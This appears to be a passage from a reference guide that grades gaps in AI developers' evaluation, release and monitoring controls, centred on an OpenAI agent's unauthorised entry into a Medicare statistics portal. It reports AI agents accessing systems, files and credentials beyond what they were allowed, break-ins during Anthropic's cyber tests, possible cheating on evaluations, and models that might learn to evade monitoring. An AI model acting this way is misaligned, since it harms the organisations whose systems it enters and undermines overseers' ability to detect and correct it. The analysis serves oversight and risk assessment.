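OpenAI decided to release the model without a robust measurement of how long a task it could handle. METR, the outside tester, noticed this gap before the system card came out, and the failed measurement itself exposed no data. METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

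### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the model accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, which Medicare keeps in separate systems.

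Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public 29 days later. Agency staff saw the email after about 36 hours, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

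The government had not detected the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch the agent in time to stop it, and once staff knew about the breach, they took weeks to warn the agency.

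### Estimates behind the grades

The "before" grades assume a reviewer who has found the gap but doesn't know of any incident. For the release, "before" means 9 July, when METR's results were already public. "Now" means the start of December 2026.

The reviewer needs to estimate how often each gap matters and how likely material harm is each time. Material harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The last column includes only harm that a working control would have prevented.

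| Gap | How often it matters, before | How often it matters, now | Chance of material harm each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.01 to 1 break-ins a year | 2 to 26 break-ins a year | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Release | 1% to 10% chance that the model is far more capable than OpenAI assumed | 0.5% to 5% chance | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, over a year |
| Monitoring | 0.1 to 10 break-ins a year | 100 to 500 break-ins a year | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |

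Most of these numbers are guesses, but some evidence supports two of the "now" figures. Anthropic found three incidents in about four months, or about nine a year. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 26 a year, assuming the incidents were independent and the review missed none.

The monitoring estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so the incidents span a little under a year. The estimate counts each organisation as one break-in, and its upper figure of 500 allows for cases the review had not yet found. It assigns each break-in a lower chance of material harm than those in Anthropic's tests, because the agent in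 Australia was looking up statistics, while Anthropic had told its models to attack something.

Multiplying the two estimates gives the added risk. For the audit grade, a chance below 1% a year counts as remote in these examples. If a range crosses 1%, the gap provisionally gets the higher grade.

The examples assume that harm bad enough for the matrix's Catastrophic column is ten times as likely as material harm. A yearly chance of at least one in 1,000 is then High, and a lower chance, down to one in a million, is Serious.

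### The grades

**These grades are this reference's own illustration. They are not the finding of any auditor, company or regulator.**

| Gap | When | Audit grade | Matrix | Added chance of material harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Before | Significant deficiency | Serious or High | 0.00001% to 0.1% |
| Evaluation | Now | Material weakness (provisional) | Serious or High | 0.002% to 2.6% |
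| Release | Before | Significant deficiency | Serious or High | 0.001% to 0.5% |
| Release | Now | Significant deficiency | Serious or High | 0.0005% to 0.25% |
| Monitoring | Before | Significant deficiency | Serious or High | 0.00001% to 0.1% |
| Monitoring | Now | Material weakness (provisional) | High | 0.01% to 5% |

The audit grades are sensitive to the 1% cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, all six would be significant deficiencies.

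**Evaluation.** The audit grade rose because break-ins were much more frequent than the reviewer had assumed. The stolen credentials and the database did not contribute to the rise, since the estimate of harm per break-in stayed the same. Three break-ins without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about whether the chance that a break-in causes one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The top of the added-risk range rose 26-fold, but the matrix result stayed the same because both the old and new ranges span the one-in-1,000 boundary.

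A compensating control would have changed this audit grade. If the public safeguards had been on and had stopped nine in ten break-ins, the top of the range would have been 0.26% and the gap would have remained a significant deficiency. But the safeguards would also have interfered with the measurement. Monitoring the logs live could have given much of the same protection without interfering, if someone could stop a run quickly.

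**Release.** The audit grade and the matrix differ mainly because they define harm differently. A loss of $10 million is enough for the matrix's worst column but is a hundredth of the audit threshold. The estimated chance that OpenAI had underestimated the model is halved because the model had been in use for almost five months, and somebody would probably have noticed if it were far ahead of its rivals. This is weak evidence about rare or hidden abilities, though.

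METR's other evidence was the compensating control. Without it, a reviewer might have put the chance of a serious underestimate at 50%, which would raise the top of the range to 2.5% and make the gap a provisional material weakness. Reviewers could disagree about how much credit this evidence deserves. A model that cheats on METR's tasks may also have cheated on the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI shared, so cheating could have distorted both. The long-term trend doesn't have that problem, but it is least useful for a model that departs from the trend, which is the case a reviewer is worried about.

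**Monitoring.** The estimated number of break-ins increased 50- to 1,000-fold, which raised both the audit grade and the matrix result. The Australian government judged the incident to be much less severe. Services Australia rated its impact "low", and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Those ratings measure something different from the ones in the table. The government was rating what happened on one portal that held aggregate statistics. If a grader used the matrix in the same way and put the damage below $100,000, the harm would be Negligible and the result no higher than Medium, even if such incidents happened all the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the same distinction in November, when he said that the direct implications were minor but that there might be more serious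 ones "in other areas", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The separation between the portal and patients' records limited the damage, but OpenAI can't claim it as a compensating control because Medicare set it up. The next website an agent enters may hold everything in one place.

The known facts also changed after the agency chose its rating in September, so anyone who relied on the rating needed to know its date. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed them. Marles had also described the agents' contact with three other Australian agencies as apparently "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed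 that its agents had accessed data in at least five government websites, some of it non-public.

### Grading when the outcome is known

The "before" rows were written after the events, so they are open to hindsight bias, which no calculation can fix. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this by asking some participants whether a city should take a precaution against a possible flood. Others read parallel evidence as part of a trial held after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three quarters of the people judging beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those judging afterwards thought skipping it had been negligent, and they also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A third group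 got a version of the trial designed to counteract hindsight, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group.

Outcome bias is slightly different. It affects how people rate a decision, even when they know the exact odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described a doctor who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as better when the man survived than when he died, though the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. They did this even though they generally felt outcomes should not count.

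Neither experiment involved auditors or AI, so the size of the effect could differ for professional graders. But the failed attempt to correct hindsight suggests that telling graders to ignore what happened won't be enough. A developer could give one grader a file that describes the controls before the incident and doesn't mention the incident, then compare that grade with one from someone who knows what happened. This would be hard to do for a widely reported break-in, so grades recorded before anything goes wrong are especially valuable.

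Graders should still learn from an incident. A useful rule is to change an estimate only if the incident is evidence about that estimate. The 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted are good evidence about how often agents break in, but the harmless contents of one portal are poor evidence about what the next one will contain. Outcome bias can make a grade too mild as well as too harsh, and I think the mild error is more tempting with the Medicare portal.

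In a post on 26 June, METR described OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a positive sign because it had revealed the model's misbehaviour. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal eight days earlier, and OpenAI hadn't yet noticed. METR had no way of knowing about this, and the agent was active during training and evaluation, which the monitoring of internal deployments may not have covered. METR also warned in the post that future models might learn to evade detection.

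### What the companies changed

What a company gives up to close a gap is some evidence of how serious it thinks the gap is. Anthropic stopped every cyber evaluation on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, a significant sacrifice because it needs those evaluations before it can release models. It promised to expand its monitoring of test transcripts and check its vendors more rigorously, and it began discussing an independent review with METR. According to its post of 31 August, it also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes this less specifically as a temporary halt in training.

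These actions suggest that Anthropic considered the gap grave, although it publicly described the incidents more mildly, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description concerns the cause and is consistent with a high severity grade, because a badly configured test can do as much damage as a misaligned model.

In August and early September, OpenAI treated the Medicare breach as a routine security matter. Kwon said staff had thought of it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. After the government announced the breach, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it had added network restrictions and monitoring. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm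 for unintended internet use. OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare portal.

The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. At that rate, a year of review would cost over $180 million. The review covers every possible incident since November 2025, so the spending reflects OpenAI's view of the monitoring gap much more than its view of one statistics portal. Public anger and the prospect of regulation probably also prompted some of the spending. Australia has since announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly".

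The failed time-horizon measurement led to no comparable pause. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after METR published its three numbers. This suggests that OpenAI considered the gap minor or thought the other evidence was good enough, and METR's conclusion supported that view. The launch is weaker evidence of the gap's severity than Anthropic's halt, because OpenAI also stood to profit from launching.
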